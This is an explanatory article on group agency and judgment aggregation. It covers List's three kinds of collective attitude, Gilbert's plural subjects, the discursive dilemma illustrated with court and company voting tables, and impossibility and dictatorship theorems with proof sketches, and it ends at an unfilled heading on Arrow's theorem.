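# Group agency and the discursive dilemma: when a group's judgments differ from its members' views

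## What does it mean to say that a group believes or wants something?

Group agency is the capacity of an organised body of people, such as a court, a company or a state, to have beliefs and goals and to act on them. Philosophers dispute whether any group really has this capacity. Much of the dispute concerns the discursive dilemma, in which majority voting gives a group inconsistent views even though each member's views are consistent. Such a group needs some way to form a view of its own, which most of its members may reject.

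People talk loosely about what groups think. They say "Teenagers like this app", "We all know the meeting is at noon" and "The court holds that the contract was void". Each sentence attributes a mental state to a group, but checking each one requires different evidence. A survey of teenagers would settle the first. For the second, it would help to ask people both what they know and what they think their colleagues know. For the third, one would read the court's ruling, because a poll of the judges' private opinions would not settle what the court holds.

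### Aggregate, common and corporate attitudes

In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, the philosopher Christian List argues that statements about what a group believes or wants describe different kinds of attitude. An attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or fearing something.

The teenagers have an aggregate attitude, which is a summary of members' attitudes under some rule, and different rules can give different results. Suppose six teenagers in ten like the app mildly and rate it +1, while the other four detest it and rate it −3. The majority likes the app, yet the average rating is −0.6. No further fact about the teenagers would show which summary is the true one. List cites the political scientist William Riker for the same point about elections, that no "will of the people" exists apart from the voting procedure that generates it. The teenagers also don't have to meet or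 think of themselves as a group. The summary serves whoever compiles it, perhaps a pollster or an advertiser.

An aggregate attitude can also emerge from what people do, without anyone asking their opinions. In the Iowa Presidential Election Market, traders buy and sell bets that pay one dollar if a given candidate wins. A risk-neutral trader who puts the candidate's chances at 60% will pay up to 60 cents for the bet. List therefore interprets the market price as the traders' aggregate degree of belief that the candidate will win.

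"We all know the meeting is at noon" usually means more than that each of us knows it. If everyone has seen the time in a calendar but suspects that the others have not, everyone knows the time, but nobody can rely on anyone else turning up. A common attitude, in List's sense, requires that every member hold the attitude, believe that every other member holds it, believe that every other member believes this, and so on.

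Common attitudes help people to coordinate, and List uses a well-known puzzle to show how much can depend on what people believe about one another's attitudes. Two divisions of an army sit on hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but either one loses if it attacks alone, so neither general will attack without being sure that the other will. They can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. The general who sends a plan cannot tell whether it arrived, the general who confirms it cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived, and further messages never make both of them sure. Ordinary institutions depend on the same structure. A banknote keeps its value because people believe that others will accept it, and believe that others believe so too. Beliefs about other people's attitudes can matter even when nobody actually holds those attitudes. A regime that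 every citizen privately hates may survive because each citizen thinks the others support it.

The court has a corporate attitude, one that a group holds as an agent in its own right. Such an attitude guides what the group does. Once the court has held the contract void, it dismisses the claim for payment, whatever any one judge would have preferred. The members need not share a corporate attitude or even know of it. List gives the example of a state that, through its intelligence services, acts on beliefs about matters most citizens have never thought about.

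Only corporate attitudes require a group agent. Aggregate and common attitudes require no agents except the individual members, so a person can accept everything said about the teenagers and the meeting and still think that group minds are a fiction.

### Quinton's summaries and Gilbert's plural subjects

In a 1975 address, which List quotes, Anthony Quinton called talk of group beliefs and emotions plainly metaphorical. To ascribe a mental state to a group is "always an indirect way of ascribing such predicates to its members". On this view, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws is to say that all or most industrial workers are. The example may be too favorable to the thesis. A social class has no meetings, officers or votes, so it is hard to see what else the sentence could mean, but Quinton's claim is harder to defend when the group is a court.

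The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives the simplest version of what the philosopher Margaret Gilbert named the summative account, on which a group believes something if and only if all or most of its members believe it. Gilbert's counterexample is a philosophy department whose members all think that eating meat is immoral but keep quiet about it for fear of how colleagues and students will react. It would be odd to say that the department believes eating meat is immoral. A defender of the summative view can add that the members' agreement must be common knowledge among them. Gilbert responds with the example of a company whose dress code committee and telephone committee happen to have exactly the same members. They all think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and they all know that they agree. The dress code committee may well believe that spandex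 is unsuitable, but the telephone committee has no view on the matter.

This second case is more telling because both committees have the same members with the same beliefs. The difference between the committees must lie elsewhere, presumably in what each exists to decide. Conversely, a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Politicians under pressure from constituents may vote for a ban that none of them personally favours, and observers will still say that the group thinks the practice should be illegal. A follower of Quinton could reply that the politicians have only made a decision, and that neither the group nor any member believes the practice should be illegal. That reply has some force, but anyone who makes it accepts that the group's position is something other than a tally of private opinions. Most theorists side with Gilbert, though Angelo Corlett has defended the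 simple summative account.

Gilbert instead bases group belief on a bond between the members. Gilbert (1987), in *Modelling collective belief*, proposed that a group believes what its members have jointly accepted. Gilbert's later work centers on joint commitment. Two people make a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to make it and both know that this has happened, as when one asks "Shall we dance?" and the other answers "Yes! Let's". Neither can then cancel the commitment alone, and each has the standing to rebuke the other for breaking it. Gilbert (2015), in *Joint Commitment*, defines a plural subject as any two or more people who are jointly committed in this way. When such people say "We believe that it is going to rain", they mean that they have committed themselves to believing it as a body, not that each of them believes it. Believing it as a body means speaking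 and acting, at least with one another, as a single believer would.

Gilbert's theory of plural subjects is less extravagant than it sounds, since she denies that a new centre of consciousness comes into being. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* takes up a more serious worry, that a commitment to doing something as a body may not amount to genuine belief. List sees a resemblance between the attitudes of plural subjects and corporate attitudes, but objects that on Gilbert's account a new subject appears whenever people do something together. He thinks common attitudes can explain most such coordination without a new subject.

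### What makes a group an agent

List calls a group an agent only if it meets a general definition of agency, which he and Philip Pettit developed in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. An agent is a system that has representations of its environment, has goals, and can act on its environment to pursue those goals in line with its representations. The definition identifies beliefs and desires by their function. A belief is any state of the system that represents how things are, and a desire is any state that sets a target for its actions. An agent needs neither consciousness nor a brain, and the definition leaves open whether it has rights or duties. The definition is deliberately so minimal that a thermostat might meet it, which List accepts as harmless.

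Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, puts more weight on flexibility. A sunflower reliably turns towards the sun, and Pettit does not count it as an agent, because it copes with only one simple kind of change. A robot that sets fallen bottles and cups upright does count if it can adjust to their size, shape and position. (It is not obvious that a thermostat is any more flexible than a sunflower, so the lower boundary of agency is blurred. Courts and firms are nowhere near it.)

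An ordinary firm can meet the definition. Its board adopts a sales forecast, which serves as the firm's representation of its market. The board also sets a profit target, and managers hire or dismiss staff based on both. The board revises the forecast when sales fall short, but the forecast stays in place when a director resigns. Similarly, a court has procedures for establishing its findings, the task of settling disputes under the law, and officers who carry out its orders.

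The people who happen to be in Times Square at a given moment each have beliefs and goals, but no procedure turns any of these into a belief or goal of the crowd. If the crowd stampedes, the best explanation is that individuals reacted to one another. List compares such a stampede to an avalanche.

Pettit describes a case closer to the borderline of group agency. Strangers on a beach see a child in danger in the water and form a human chain to reach it. They share a goal and a plan, and they act together. But nothing about the group determines what it would have done had there been a life raft, or had the child been stuck on a crumbling cliff. One could only guess what those individuals would have worked out on the spot. A corporation, church or club has standing procedures for making new plans as circumstances change, so there is a fact, if a somewhat vague one, about what it would do.

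List adds a requirement of rationality, which is more demanding for groups than for people. Observers still treat a muddled person as an agent because they know what humans are like in general. They don't presume that a group is an agent, so if its behaviour doesn't fit any reasonably steady set of beliefs and goals, they naturally conclude that it never was one. Occasional lapses are tolerable in both groups and people. Whether a group that passes all these tests is an agent in the full sense, or only something that is useful to treat as one, is a further question.

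### The vocabulary of judgment aggregation

If group agents must be fairly rational, it matters whether a group can combine its members' conflicting views into a coherent set. Judgment aggregation theory addresses this problem, and *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) sets out its basic terms.

A *proposition* is a statement that someone can accept or reject. Suppose that a government of three ministers must take a position on three propositions, adapted from an example of List's:

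- The government can afford a budget deficit.
- If the government can afford a budget deficit, it should spend more on health care.
- The government should spend more on health care.

These three propositions and their negations make up the *agenda*, which has six propositions. A *judgment set* contains all the propositions on the agenda that a given person or group accepts. It is *complete* if it includes either the proposition or its negation for each of the three, and *consistent* if everything in it could be true at once. A minister who thinks a deficit affordable and has no opinion on health care has an incomplete judgment set. A minister who accepts the first two propositions and denies the third has a complete but inconsistent set. Of the eight complete judgment sets on this agenda, four are consistent, assuming, as is usual in logic, that a conditional is false only when its first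 part is true and its second part is false.

A *profile* lists every member's judgment set. Suppose two ministers accept all three propositions, while the third accepts that a deficit is affordable and rejects the other two. An *aggregation rule* assigns the group one judgment set for each possible profile, written J = F(J₁, J₂, J₃). Under majority voting, the group accepts a proposition when more than half the members do. Here the government accepts the deficit proposition unanimously and the other two by two votes to one, which is a complete and consistent result. An aggregation rule need not be fair. It could always copy one minister's judgments, or always reverse them. Each of the three ministers can hold any of four consistent judgment sets, so a rule must handle 64 profiles, and majority voting gives inconsistent results for some of them.

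A judgment is the acceptance or rejection of a proposition, normally as true or false, whereas a preference is a ranking of alternatives. A minister can judge that the government should spend more on health care and still, with an election coming, prefer that it cut taxes. Theorists of voting have mostly studied preferences among candidates or policies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* points out that this work leaves aside the many cases in which a group has to take a position on several logically connected propositions. But the newer theory of judgment aggregation can also cover preferences. List represents a ranking as a set of judgments on propositions of the form "x is preferable to y" and rules out rankings that run in a circle.

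Judgments also differ from degrees of belief. If three ministers are 90%, 60% and 30% confident that a deficit is affordable, their average confidence is 60%. Averaging has an advantage because, as List notes, the average of several coherent sets of probabilities is itself coherent. But 60% confidence does not settle whether the treasury should plan for a deficit, and a court that is 60% confident of a breach must still find for one side.

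An accurate summary of the members' opinions may not be the group's own answer to a question. A landlord waiting to hear whether a firm will renew its lease, for example, has to know whether they need the members' opinions or the firm's answer and, if they need the firm's answer, which procedure produces it.

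## How can consistent members produce an inconsistent group?

The obvious way for a court or firm to reach its own answer is to let its members vote. The discursive dilemma arises when they vote on logically connected questions.

### The contract case

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under a simplified version of contract law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges disagree as follows.

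| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge applies the law correctly. Judge 1 thinks the contract was valid but sees no breach. Judge 2 thinks the defendant did what the alleged contract forbade, but that the contract was not valid. Only Judge 3 finds both conditions met, and so finds the defendant liable. Yet a court that decides all three questions by majority vote will hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant breached it and that the defendant is not liable, a combination the law rules out.

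The group is inconsistent because different majorities support the two findings. Judges 1 and 3 think the contract is valid, and Judges 2 and 3 think there was a breach, so only Judge 3 accepts both. Pettit (2001) shows in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that this can happen in a group of any size, as long as only a minority of members accept all the premises. Among 100 shareholders, 60 might accept one premise and 60 another, while as few as 20 accept both.

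A court has to give one verdict, and it could reach it in two ways. If the judges vote directly on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on the contract and the breach and then apply the law to the results, the defendant loses. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, sees a solid argument for each method. Voting on liability respects the decision each judge would have made alone. Voting on the issues ensures that the court's ruling, like each judge's own, rests on the kind of reasons the law requires.

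### From court procedure to a group's own views

Vacca published a similar example in 1921, according to List, who credits Horacio Spector with pointing this out in 2009. The modern discussion began with two American law professors, Kornhauser and Sager. *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager 1986) considers a convicted defendant who appeals on two grounds, that the police coerced a confession and that the jury was improperly selected. Either ground would be enough to overturn the conviction. One judge accepts only the ground about the confession, another accepts only the ground about the jury, and the third accepts neither. If the court votes ground by ground, each ground fails by two votes to one and the conviction stands, although two of the three judges think the trial was unfair.

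Kornhauser and Sager called this a "paradoxical outcome". It seemed unfair to them to keep someone in prison because two judges could not agree on what had gone wrong at the trial. But they also saw a case for voting ground by ground, since it could help the court treat similar cases alike.

The contract case isn't in this 1986 article, though many later writers, List among them, trace it there. Mongin dates the case to 1993 and the name "doctrinal paradox" to a 1992 article by Kornhauser alone. For these legal scholars, the paradox was that two ways of counting the same judges' votes could give opposite verdicts, and the practical question was which way a court should use. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, proposed that the judges settle this by a "metavote", after discussing, for example, how serious the consequences would be and whether the outcome or the reasoning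 mattered more.

Pettit's 2001 paper renamed the problem the discursive dilemma. Pettit preferred "discursive" because the problem can arise whenever a group bases its judgments on reasons, with or without a legal doctrine. "Dilemma" seemed better than "paradox" because the group faces a hard choice rather than a paradox in the strict sense.

The change went beyond the name, because List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, drew the more general lesson that a group taking a majority vote on each of several connected propositions may reach inconsistent judgments even though every member's judgments are consistent. Let *p* be "the contract was valid", *q* "there was a breach" and *r* "the defendant is liable". The law holds that *r* is true if and only if *p* and *q* both are, but the majority accepts *p*, *q* and not-*r*. Readers can see the inconsistency from the bottom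 row of the table alone, without comparing two voting procedures or deciding which propositions are premises and which is the conclusion.

Mongin argues that this formal step was the real novelty, since it was always obvious that committees outside the courts could face the same problem. He also thinks it has a drawback, because to get a contradiction in ordinary logic, List and Pettit treat the legal doctrine as one more proposition, which all three judges accept. Lawyers might object that a doctrine is a rule or a command, not a statement that can be true or false, and that a court doesn't vote on it along with the facts of the case. The objection matters for legal theory but less for the question of what a group believes, because a court that announced a valid contract, a breach and no liability would conflict with the law it was applying, however one classifies the doctrine.

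### A proposal that every member rejects

In the contract case, each possible verdict has the support of at least one judge. List and Pettit describe a case in which the members' reasons support a conclusion that none of them accepts. The employee-owners of a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to give up the rise if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

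| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Pay sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three employees vote against the plan, each because of one objection that the others don't share. But each objection loses by two votes to one, so the group accepts all the conditions it had agreed would justify the sacrifice. If the employees let the votes on the conditions decide, the company will buy the guard even though every employee opposes it. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, considers this the starkest way a group's judgment can differ from its members' judgments. No reasonable count of the employees' opinions about the pay sacrifice would show that the group is committed to it.

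A group can accept every condition for a plan that none of its members supports only if there are at least three conditions. Any two majorities in the same group share at least one member, so with only two conditions, somebody would accept both and vote for the plan. Three majorities need not have any member in common. With more conditions, each one can pass by a larger majority. If ten employees vote on ten conditions and each rejects a different one, every condition passes by nine votes to one, but the plan still has no supporters.

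Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, accept that this pattern can arise in any group of three or more people, but give an example in which it is harmless. Three friends are choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa think the quality of the food should decide it, while Jane cares only about convenience. Lisa and Jane think the rib restaurant has the better food. Patricia disagrees, so she prefers the bistro. Jane also prefers the bistro, because it is just around the corner. The majority views on the reasons therefore favour the rib restaurant, but two of the three friends want to go to the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager think they should go there. The friends are combining preferences, and nobody needs the group to have a single set of reasons for its choice of dinner.

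The employees are more like the judges than like the friends, because they have agreed on what would justify the sacrifice, and the seriousness of the danger and the effectiveness of the guard are matters of fact. The third condition, that the loss be bearable, fits less well if it means bearable for each employee individually. Employee 3 is presumably the best judge of Employee 3's own finances, so it is odd for two colleagues to outvote that judgment. The example works best if the employees all judge the same thing, such as whether a typical member of staff could bear the loss.

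### Decisions made months apart

Pettit grants that people often support the same decision for different reasons, in which case there may be no shared premises to vote on. But a group that never votes on reasons can still face the dilemma, because its earlier decisions can serve as premises for later ones.

List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces in January, after a majority vote of its members, that it will cut taxes if elected. In June, after another majority vote, it announces that it will raise defence spending. In September it must decide whether to reduce other spending. If the party has ruled out borrowing, its two earlier decisions commit it to doing so, but a majority will not necessarily vote for that.

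Pettit shows how the votes might fall in a slightly different version, in which the party promises in March not to raise taxes. One member wants to keep taxes down and pay for more defence by spending less elsewhere. Another also wants to keep taxes down, but would cut defence and spend more elsewhere. A third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget could balance. But the party votes two to one against a tax rise, two to one for more defence spending and two to one for more spending elsewhere.

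No member has to change their mind between March and September for this to happen. When the last vote comes, the party can overrule its current majority, go back on an earlier promise or campaign on an inconsistent programme. Pettit thinks that tolerating the contradiction would make the party a laughing-stock. He also argues that any group with a continuing purpose will face such choices sooner or later, because it builds up a record of judgments that limits what it can consistently decide next. His argument doesn't show how often members' votes will conflict with that record, which is an empirical question.

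Courts that follow precedent can face the same problem. Mongin imagines that the three judges in the contract case sat separately and that a fourth judge must later make sense of their decisions. The fourth judge could follow their verdicts, most of which favour the defendant, or their majority findings on the issues, which together favour the plaintiff. Mongin believes that Kornhauser and Sager were originally interested in this kind of consistency over time, and turned to judges who vote together because that problem was easier.

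### When majority voting can fail

All of these cases share a logical structure. A set of propositions is *minimally inconsistent* if they cannot all be true together, but removing any one of them would make the rest consistent. The three ministers' agenda contains such a set: a budget deficit is affordable, if a deficit is affordable then the government should spend more on health care, and the government should not spend more on health care. Adding "Taxes are too high" would give a set that is inconsistent but not minimally so, because removing that statement would leave the contradiction in place.

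Majority voting can produce inconsistent judgments whenever the agenda has a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. List attributes this result to his 2007 work with Franz Dietrich and to work by Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe from the same year. Suppose each minister rejects a different one of the three propositions and accepts the other two. Each minister is consistent, because any two of the propositions can be true together. But each proposition gets two votes out of three, so the government accepts all three. Of the 64 possible profiles for the three ministers, only the six that give each minister a different one of these three judgment sets lead to an inconsistent result.

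The same method works for any minimally inconsistent set with at least three propositions. If the group is divided into three equal parts, and each part rejects a different proposition but accepts the rest of the set, then every member is consistent and every proposition wins at least two thirds of the votes.

If the agenda's minimally inconsistent sets are all pairs, such as a proposition and its negation, majority voting by consistent members always produces consistent group judgments. To be inconsistent, the group would have to accept two incompatible propositions, each by a majority. Any two majorities share at least one member, who would have to accept both propositions and would therefore be inconsistent.

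Given the agreed legal doctrine, the minimally inconsistent set in the contract case is "the contract was valid", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable". The four propositions in the employees' set are the three conditions for the pay sacrifice and the rejection of the sacrifice.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described another instance, Condorcet's paradox, which concerns rankings. In an example that Kornhauser and Sager discuss in a 1986 article, three judges rank three possible rationales, A, B and C, for a decision, from best to worst. Judge R ranks them A, C, B. Judge S ranks them B, A, C, and Judge T ranks them C, B, A. Written as judgments, the rankings are as follows.

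| | B is better than A | C is better than B | A is better than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge R | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge S | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge T | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The majority ranks B above A, C above B and A above C, which is a cycle. Any two of these propositions are compatible, but no ranking can satisfy all three. As with the ministers, each judge rejects a different proposition and the group accepts them all.

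Kornhauser and Sager took this example from Judge Frank Easterbrook, who had used such cycles to argue that courts with several judges cannot be consistent. They replied that judges choose the answer they think best and do not vote on rationales two at a time. They also maintained that a court will be consistent if each of its judges is, but by "consistent" they meant that it will decide the same case the same way each time. A court can do that and still make contradictory judgments on different questions. Their own example of a criminal appeal, a few pages later, has the same logical structure as the cycle they had set aside.

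Condorcet may have understood the connection better than many later writers. Mongin points out that Condorcet treated a voter's preferences as the acceptance or rejection of propositions, and called the propositions the majority chose an "inconsistent system". In 1952 the French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud extended Condorcet's approach from preferences to opinions of every kind. List and Pettit did not know of Guilbaud's work when they developed their theory fifty years later.

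## Why does no simple voting rule avoid the problem?

A group that keeps contradicting itself under majority voting might try another rule, such as requiring a two-thirds majority or giving the chair extra votes. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no rule in a very broad class can guarantee consistent group judgments. Later theorems extended the result to rules that give some members more weight than others.

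### Four conditions on a rule

The theorem applies to any group of two or more members whose agenda contains two logically independent propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and the negations of all three. In the contract case, P could be "the contract was valid" and Q "there was a breach", so that "P and Q" represents liability. List (2012), in *Judgment aggregation*, states the theorem with four conditions on F, the group's aggregation rule.

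Universal domain requires F to give a result for every possible profile of complete and consistent judgment sets. A group normally chooses its procedure before it knows what its members will think about future cases, so a procedure that works only for some combinations of opinions could fail at any time. List and Pettit call this condition "scarcely contestable". It assumes that every member is consistent and has a view on every issue, which is seldom true of real people. But this makes the theorem stronger, since a rule that fails when all members meet these standards will not do better when some don't.

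Collective rationality requires the group's judgment set to be complete and consistent as well. A court has to decide each issue one way or the other, and nobody could carry out a ruling that contradicted itself.

Anonymity means that the result stays the same if members swap judgment sets. If two judges exchanged all their opinions about a case, the court's ruling would not change. The result may depend on the size of a majority, but not on who belongs to it.

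Systematicity is the least familiar of the four. Reading ∈ as "belongs to" and ⇔ as "if and only if", it requires the following for any two profiles and any propositions R and S on the agenda:

If R ∈ Jᵢ ⇔ S ∈ J′ᵢ for every member i, then R ∈ F(J₁, …, Jₙ) ⇔ S ∈ F(J′₁, …, J′ₙ).

Suppose only Judges 1 and 3 accept that a contract was valid, and in another case only the same two judges accept that there was a breach. The condition requires the court to accept both findings or neither. List divides the condition into two parts. *Independence* makes the group's judgment on a proposition depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and *neutrality* applies the same standard to every proposition. The condition is attractive because it treats issues even-handedly, though List and Pettit admit that it is more controversial than the others.

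Majority voting meets every condition except collective rationality. The same is true of rules that require a two-thirds majority or unanimity, and of the perverse rule of accepting whatever a minority accepts. According to the theorem, no rule meets all four conditions. The result also holds if the agenda contains "P or Q" or "if P then Q" instead of "P and Q", so it applies to the example of the three ministers and their budget.

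### A proof by counting

If a rule met all four conditions, it would have to accept both or reject both of any two propositions with the same number of supporters. Systematicity requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition. Anonymity requires that only the number of those members matter. To show that no such rule exists, it is enough to find one profile in which treating equally supported propositions alike violates another of the conditions.

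If a group has an even number of members, half may accept P while the other half reject it. P and not-P then have equal support. If the group accepts both, it contradicts itself, and if it accepts neither, its judgment set is incomplete. Breaking the tie with a casting vote violates anonymity, and treating the tie as a "no" violates systematicity, because it favours not-P over P.

List and Pettit point out that the result also holds for groups with an odd number of members, so ties are not the real source of the difficulty. Suppose a group has n members, where n is odd and at least three. One member accepts only P and another accepts only Q. Of the rest, (n − 1)/2 accept both and the other (n − 3)/2 accept neither. The table shows the result for any odd n and for a group of five.

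| Members who accept | Number | If n = 5 | P? | Q? | Not both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both P and Q | (n − 1)/2 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only P | 1 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only Q | 1 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Neither | (n − 3)/2 | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Supporters | | | (n + 1)/2 = 3 | (n + 1)/2 = 3 | (n + 1)/2 = 3 |

P, Q and "not both" have equal support, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the group rejects them, it must accept their negations to satisfy completeness, but not-P, not-Q and "P and Q" are also inconsistent together. Either result violates collective rationality, so no rule can meet all four conditions.

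Majority voting, a four-vote threshold and the minority rule all fail on the same profile of five members' judgments. Three members accept P, three accept Q and three accept "not both", and in each case the other two accept the negation. Majority voting accepts P, Q and "not both", which are inconsistent. With a four-vote threshold, the group accepts none of these propositions or their negations, so it has no view on any of them. The minority rule accepts not-P, not-Q and "P and Q", which are also inconsistent.

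When n = 3, everyone accepts at least one of the two propositions, and the profile is the same as in the contract case. Every rule that meets the other conditions, not just majority voting, fails on the three judges' opinions.

### Giving some members more votes

Many real groups do not treat their members alike. Shareholders, for example, usually have one vote per share. Such rules violate anonymity, so the 2002 theorem does not cover them. List reports that in 2006 Pauly and van Hees dropped anonymity, kept the agenda and the other three conditions, and showed that the only rules left are dictatorships, in which the group's judgment set is always that of one particular member: F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = Jᵢ, with the same i for every profile.

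A shareholder with more than half the votes is a dictator in this technical sense, even if they take advice and bully no one, because the company's judgments will match theirs whatever the other shareholders think. A member who has been on the winning side of every vote so far is not necessarily a dictator, because the match must hold for every possible profile. If no shareholder has enough votes to dictate the result, voting by shares on P, Q and "P and Q" will fail at some profile.

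The proof depends on the idea of a *winning coalition*, which is a set of members such that the group accepts a proposition whenever exactly those members accept it. By systematicity, the same coalitions win on every proposition. Under majority voting among three judges, for example, the winning coalitions are each pair of judges and all three together. List uses this idea to prove a more general theorem, but the reasoning is easiest to follow on this small agenda.

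The whole group must be a winning coalition. Suppose every member accepts P and rejects Q, and so accepts "not both P and Q". If unanimous support were not enough, the group would have to reject all three judgments and accept not-P, Q and "P and Q", but "P and Q" contradicts not-P.

For any coalition, either it wins or the remaining members together win, but not both. This is because when the coalition accepts P and everyone else accepts not-P, the group must accept exactly one of the two. Since the whole group wins, the empty coalition does not.

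Adding members to a winning coalition cannot make it lose. Suppose C wins, and D is a larger coalition that contains it. Suppose also that the members of C accept both P and Q, the other members of D accept only P, and everyone else accepts neither. The group accepts "P and Q", because exactly the members of C do, so it must also accept P. Since exactly the members of D accept P, D wins too.

If two coalitions each win, their overlap must win too. If exactly the members of C accept P, exactly the members of D accept Q, and both coalitions win, then the group accepts P and accepts Q, so it must also accept "P and Q". Only the people in both coalitions accept "P and Q". Majority voting can't meet this requirement because the overlap of two majorities may not be a majority. In the contract case, only Judge 3 belongs to both majorities, so to stay consistent the court would have to find liability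 on Judge 3's vote alone.

The overlap of all the winning coalitions also wins, because overlaps of winning coalitions win. It therefore has at least one member, i. The coalition of everyone except i cannot win, because every winning coalition contains i. So i alone must win, as must every coalition that includes i. The group therefore accepts exactly what i accepts, which makes i a dictator.

### Which agendas leave only a dictator

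Mongin objects that systematicity has "no normative standing", and that theorists can defend it only for its technical convenience. In particular, neutrality treats premises and conclusions as interchangeable, although premises are reasons for conclusions and not the other way round. The objection seems right, since a court might reasonably want a stricter standard for one finding than for another. It therefore matters how much of the theorem still holds if a rule must satisfy independence but not neutrality, so that each proposition can have its own standard.

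On the contract agenda, not much survives. Suppose a court finds that there was a valid contract only if all three judges think so, and otherwise finds that there was not. It applies the same test to breach and to liability. The judges unanimously accept liability exactly when they unanimously accept both of the conditions for it, so the court's findings never conflict. In the contract case it would find no valid contract, no breach and no liability. This rule has no dictator, and it treats the judges equally. It gives up neutrality, because a "yes" needs three votes and a "no" needs only one. (It also has the court declare that there was no breach when two of its three judges think there was.)

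Other agendas do not allow this. Suppose a group has to rank three policies, A, B and C, without ties. If everyone agrees that C is better than A, accepting "A is better than B" commits the group to "C is better than B". If everyone agrees instead that B is better than A, accepting "C is better than B" commits it to "C is better than A". And if everyone agrees that B is better than C, accepting "C is better than A" commits it to "B is better than A". The chain leads from "A is better than B" to its negation without contradiction, because each step assumes that everyone agrees on something different. List calls an agenda *totally blocked* if chains of this kind lead from every proposition on it to every other.

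A coalition that wins on one proposition in these chains also wins on the next. Suppose R, together with some background propositions, entails S. Let a coalition that wins on R accept both R and S, let everyone else reject both, and let all members accept the background. The group accepts R because the coalition wins on it, and accepts the background because everyone does (List makes this respect for unanimity a separate condition). It must therefore accept S. Since only the coalition supports S, the coalition wins on S too. If chains connect every proposition to every other, the same coalitions win on all of them. The group then applies one standard to every proposition, although nobody required it to, so Mongin's objection does not help on a totally blocked agenda.

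The court can have different standards for "yes" and "no" because its agenda isn't totally blocked, since no chain of inferences leads from a negative finding to a positive one. Chains can still connect negative findings. "There was no valid contract" leads to "the defendant is not liable", which in turn leads to "there was no breach" if everyone agrees that the contract was valid.

The other two agenda conditions are simpler. An agenda is *non-simple* if it has a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, which is exactly the condition under which majority voting can fail. It is *even-number-negatable* if it has a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when an even number of its propositions are negated. The contract agenda meets this condition because negating the first two propositions in its minimally inconsistent set gives "the contract was not valid", "there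 was no breach" and "the defendant is not liable", which can all be true.

Only an unusual agenda fails this test. Suppose three members of a rescue team must judge whether the north road is open, whether the south road is open, and whether the two roads are in the same state (both open or both closed). The team accepts a proposition if an odd number of members (one or all three) accept it, and rejects it otherwise. This strange rule never produces an inconsistency. On this agenda, three answers are consistent exactly when the number of "yes" answers is odd. Each member says "yes" an odd number of times, so the three members' total is also odd. The total can be odd only if an odd number of propositions each received an odd number of "yes" answers, so the team accepts either one proposition or all three. The rule also meets all four of the original conditions. The third proposition links the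 first two by "if and only if", the one common connective that cannot replace "and" in the theorem of 2002.

Such a rule is unappealing because the team would deny that the north road is open when two members think it is, but decide that it is open if one of them changed their mind. *Monotonicity* excludes such rules by requiring that extra support for a proposition never cause the group to drop it. Theorists who require monotonicity no longer need the condition about even numbers.

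List brings together four theorems that identify exactly which agendas leave no alternative to a dictator. Nehring and Puppe had the idea first, while studying rules that voters cannot manipulate by voting insincerely. Dokow and Holzman, and Dietrich and List, then proved related results. All four theorems assume universal domain, collective rationality and at least three members.

| Agenda | Further conditions on the rule | Rules that remain | Proved by |
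|---|---|---|---|
| Non-simple and even-number-negatable | Systematicity | Dictatorships and inverse dictatorships | Dietrich and List |
| Non-simple | Systematicity and monotonicity | Dictatorships | Nehring and Puppe |
| Totally blocked and even-number-negatable | Independence and respect for unanimity | Dictatorships | Dokow and Holzman; Dietrich and List in part |
| Totally blocked | Independence, respect for unanimity and monotonicity | Dictatorships | Nehring and Puppe |

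Under an inverse dictatorship, the group always accepts the opposite of what one particular member accepts. This gives consistent judgments on some agendas, such as ranking a set of options, because reversing a ranking produces another ranking.

Each theorem works in both directions, so if an agenda lacks the property in the left-hand column, some other rule satisfies the conditions, as the unanimous court and the rescue team illustrate. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, calls a result of this type the field's "canonical theorem". The properties are also fairly easy to meet. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, apply the same mathematics to conflicting interpretations of vague words instead of conflicting members. Their results cover any agenda that has more than one open question and contains every combination of its propositions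 formed with "not" and "and". Every such agenda is totally blocked and even-number-negatable. A court that had to rule on P, Q and every such combination of the two could not use the unanimity rule that worked for liability alone.

### Arrow's theorem

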